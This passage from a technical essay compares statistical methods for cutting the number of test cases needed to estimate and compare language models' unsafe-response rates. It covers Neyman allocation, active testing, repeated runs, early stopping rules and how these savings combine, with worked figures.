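A threshold of 0.97 is the best of these three for most domains, because it keeps almost exactly the original design's 80% chance of detection. But the error rate for an exception is still three times the usual 5%.

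### Putting cases where outcomes vary most

The two-stage plan spends its later cases on open verdicts. Most of the cost-saving methods that researchers published in 2026 instead try to estimate one overall average as precisely as possible. Many of them build on a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. If group h contains N_h cases and its outcomes have a standard deviation of S_h, the best number to sample from it is proportional to both:

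$$n_h \propto N_h S_h$$

This can leave a rare harm almost untested. Suppose an evaluator has three domains that count equally towards the average, and tuning roughly halves the unsafe rate in each. The budget is about 42,700 cases per model, just enough for a separate verdict on each domain.

| Baseline unsafe rate | Needed for a verdict | Neyman allocation | Equal error in every rate |
|---|---|---|---|
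| 10% | about 400 | about 29,900 | about 38,200 |
| 1% | about 3,830 | about 9,700 | about 4,100 |
| 0.1% | about 38,500 | about 3,100 | about 400 |

Neyman allocation gives the most cases to the domain that needs the fewest. With 3,100 cases, the chance of detecting a real improvement in the rarest harm is only about 17%.

The evaluator doesn't know the standard deviations in advance and has to estimate them as results come in. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) starts with a few cases in every group. For each further case, it draws a plausible variance for each group from the results so far, then picks the group where one more case would reduce the error most. On a collection of online comments, this lowered the squared error of the overall average by about 7% to 14% compared with equal allocation.

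Simpler versions, which treat the first variance estimates as exact, could do more than ten times worse when the initial samples were small. This failure would be likely with safety data. At an unsafe rate of 0.5%, a first sample of 100 cases has a 61% chance of containing no unsafe responses. The estimated variance is then zero, and the simpler versions stop testing that group.

Two of the 2026 methods aim for an accurate score on every item rather than a single accurate average. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, minimise the largest error on any item. They had automated graders score 1,000 prompt-response pairs repeatedly, and sent more queries to the pairs whose scores varied most. About 50,000 queries allocated this way gave roughly the same worst error as 100,000 spread evenly, although the first 20,164 had to be spread evenly to learn the variances. The method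 in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) also chooses between graders with different costs and reliability.

Saha and colleagues' goal seems right for separate verdicts, but the allocation depends on the scale used to measure error. Requiring an equal error in every unsafe rate produces the last column of the table, which gives the rarest harm even fewer cases than Neyman allocation does. An error of half a percentage point is small for a rate of 10%, but it is five times a rate of 0.1%. Requiring an equal error in every log-odds ratio instead produces the same numbers as the "needed for a verdict" column.

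Neyman allocation is more useful inside a domain, where the evaluator wants a single average. Suppose half of the fraud prompts use an attack that succeeds against the baseline 1.9% of the time, and the other half use one that succeeds 0.1% of the time. Sampling the first half more heavily, and weighting the results to correct for this, would reduce the cases needed by about 28%, from 3,830 to about 2,750. The evaluator has to know beforehand which attacks are likely to work, perhaps from testing an earlier version of the model.

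### Using a cheap model to choose the cases

In active testing, the evaluator grades only part of a large pool of cases, selected with the help of a cheaper model. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a small stand-in model answer every question ten times. They sorted the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of those answers varied, then used an approximate Neyman rule to decide how many of the stronger model's answers to grade from each group. This saved an average of 22.9% of the grading budget at the same precision.

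Tests of the method used academic and image-understanding questions with checkable answers, and the target was again the average over the whole pool. The method probably would not work as well for refusals. A stand-in model that refuses a harmful request ten times out of ten is perfectly consistent, but its consistency is weak evidence of whether a different model will comply. The baseline's graded responses are probably a better guide to where the tuned model will fail, at least if the two models' failures overlap.

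Other methods divide repeated runs among tasks. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) run every task a few times, estimate how much its outcome varies, and give the remaining runs to the most variable tasks. With average budgets of 8 to 64 runs per task, this reduced the variance of the benchmark average by 12.8% to 33.6% compared with giving every task the same number of runs.

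Shen and colleagues' way of reusing the early results would also help in a staged safety evaluation. If a group with no early failures gets few further cases while a group with several gets many, pooling each group's results from both stages makes the average unsafe rate look too low, because the extra testing corrects estimates that started too high by chance but does little to correct those that started too low. Shen and colleagues avoid this by calculating a separate average for each stage and deciding before the evaluation starts how much each will count. An evaluator who does the same can use the first stage's results to plan the second without biasing the estimated rates.

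Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, choose between new tasks and repeated runs before seeing any outcome. In one design, they ran each of 880 coding tasks once and a random 220 of them a second time. The paired runs rarely disagreed, so the unobserved runs could not change the score much, and this justified a narrower confidence interval. The median interval was 30.6% narrower than with ordinary random sampling of the same 1,100 outputs.

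That interval covers only the score on a fixed set of tasks and planned runs. New cases are still more useful than repeated runs of the same cases for estimating performance on requests outside the test set.

### Stopping early

Stopping rules reduce the number of cases a test needs by ending it once the results are clear enough. *Knowing When to Stop*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes software that stops testing when the 97% interval for a score is narrower than a chosen width, 5 percentage points by default. The software applies the rule separately to each group the evaluator defines, so it can keep testing one domain after stopping in another. Across nine test settings, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs.

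Those settings had 200 items with up to ten runs each, and none had a success rate near 1%. The default width is far too large for the running example, because a model with an unsafe rate just above 1% would reach it after about 75 cases. For estimated rates below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before checking it, so a model with a 0.5% rate would run for about 940 cases. To match the precision of 3,830 cases per model, the evaluator would need interval widths of about 0.7 percentage points for the baseline and 0.5 for the tuned model.

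The default prior for a group's average is centred on 50% and treats rates below 5% as unlikely. By default, the software also keeps every item's estimated rate at 0.25% or higher for numerical stability, so it cannot correctly estimate the rate for a model that is unsafe on 0.1% of cases.

An evaluator who wants a verdict rather than a narrow interval can stop when the probability of improvement is high enough. A Bayesian posterior remains valid under any stopping rule if the model and prior are right. But extra checks still raise the chance of a false verdict in a domain where tuning does nothing. Without borrowing, checking for a probability of 0.95 both halfway and at the end raises that chance from 5% to about 8%. Requiring 0.97 at both checks brings it back to 5%.

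To keep an 80% chance of detection with this higher threshold, the evaluator has to plan for up to 4,290 cases per model. Many domains stop at the halfway look, either because the probability has reached 0.97 or because the tuned model has given at least as many unsafe responses as the baseline, so the average is about 3,160 cases whether tuning reaches the target or has no effect. This saves 17% without assuming anything about other domains.

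Some adaptive methods look for failures instead of measuring how common they are. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) directs a small number of trials towards scenarios where an AI agent is likely to fail in ways that matter. This is useful for finding problems to fix, but not for estimating an unsafe rate.

### Which savings combine

The table compares the main ways to reduce the 3,830 cases per model that each domain needs on its own.

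| Method | Cases per model in each domain | What the evaluator has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Same cases for both models | about 1,230 to 3,680 | The models fail on some of the same cases |
| Borrowing, capped at half | about 1,915 | Tuning has nearly the same effect in every domain |
| Neyman allocation inside a domain | about 2,750 in the fraud example | Earlier results show which prompts are likely to cause failures |
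| Early stopping with two looks | about 3,160 on average | The evaluator keeps to the planned looks and thresholds |

Using the same cases for both models combines well with the other three. If the baseline shares half of the tuned model's failures, pairing reduces the number of cases to about 2,470, and two planned looks reduce the average to about 2,040. Together they save nearly as much as capped borrowing and keep the false improvement rate at about 5% in every domain, including exceptions. Adding Neyman allocation inside each domain could save more.

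Borrowing can also be combined with pairing. If capped at half, it would reduce the number of shared cases needed to about 1,240. It combines less well with early stopping, because domains that stop early tend to have exaggerated effects, which borrowing then carries into other domains' estimates. Neyman allocation across domains makes separate verdicts harder to reach, with or without borrowing, because it takes cases away from the rarest harms. A multilevel model can replace the pairwise weights in any of these combinations, but the evaluator still has to simulate the complete plan, because error rates calculated for each part separately do not apply to the whole.
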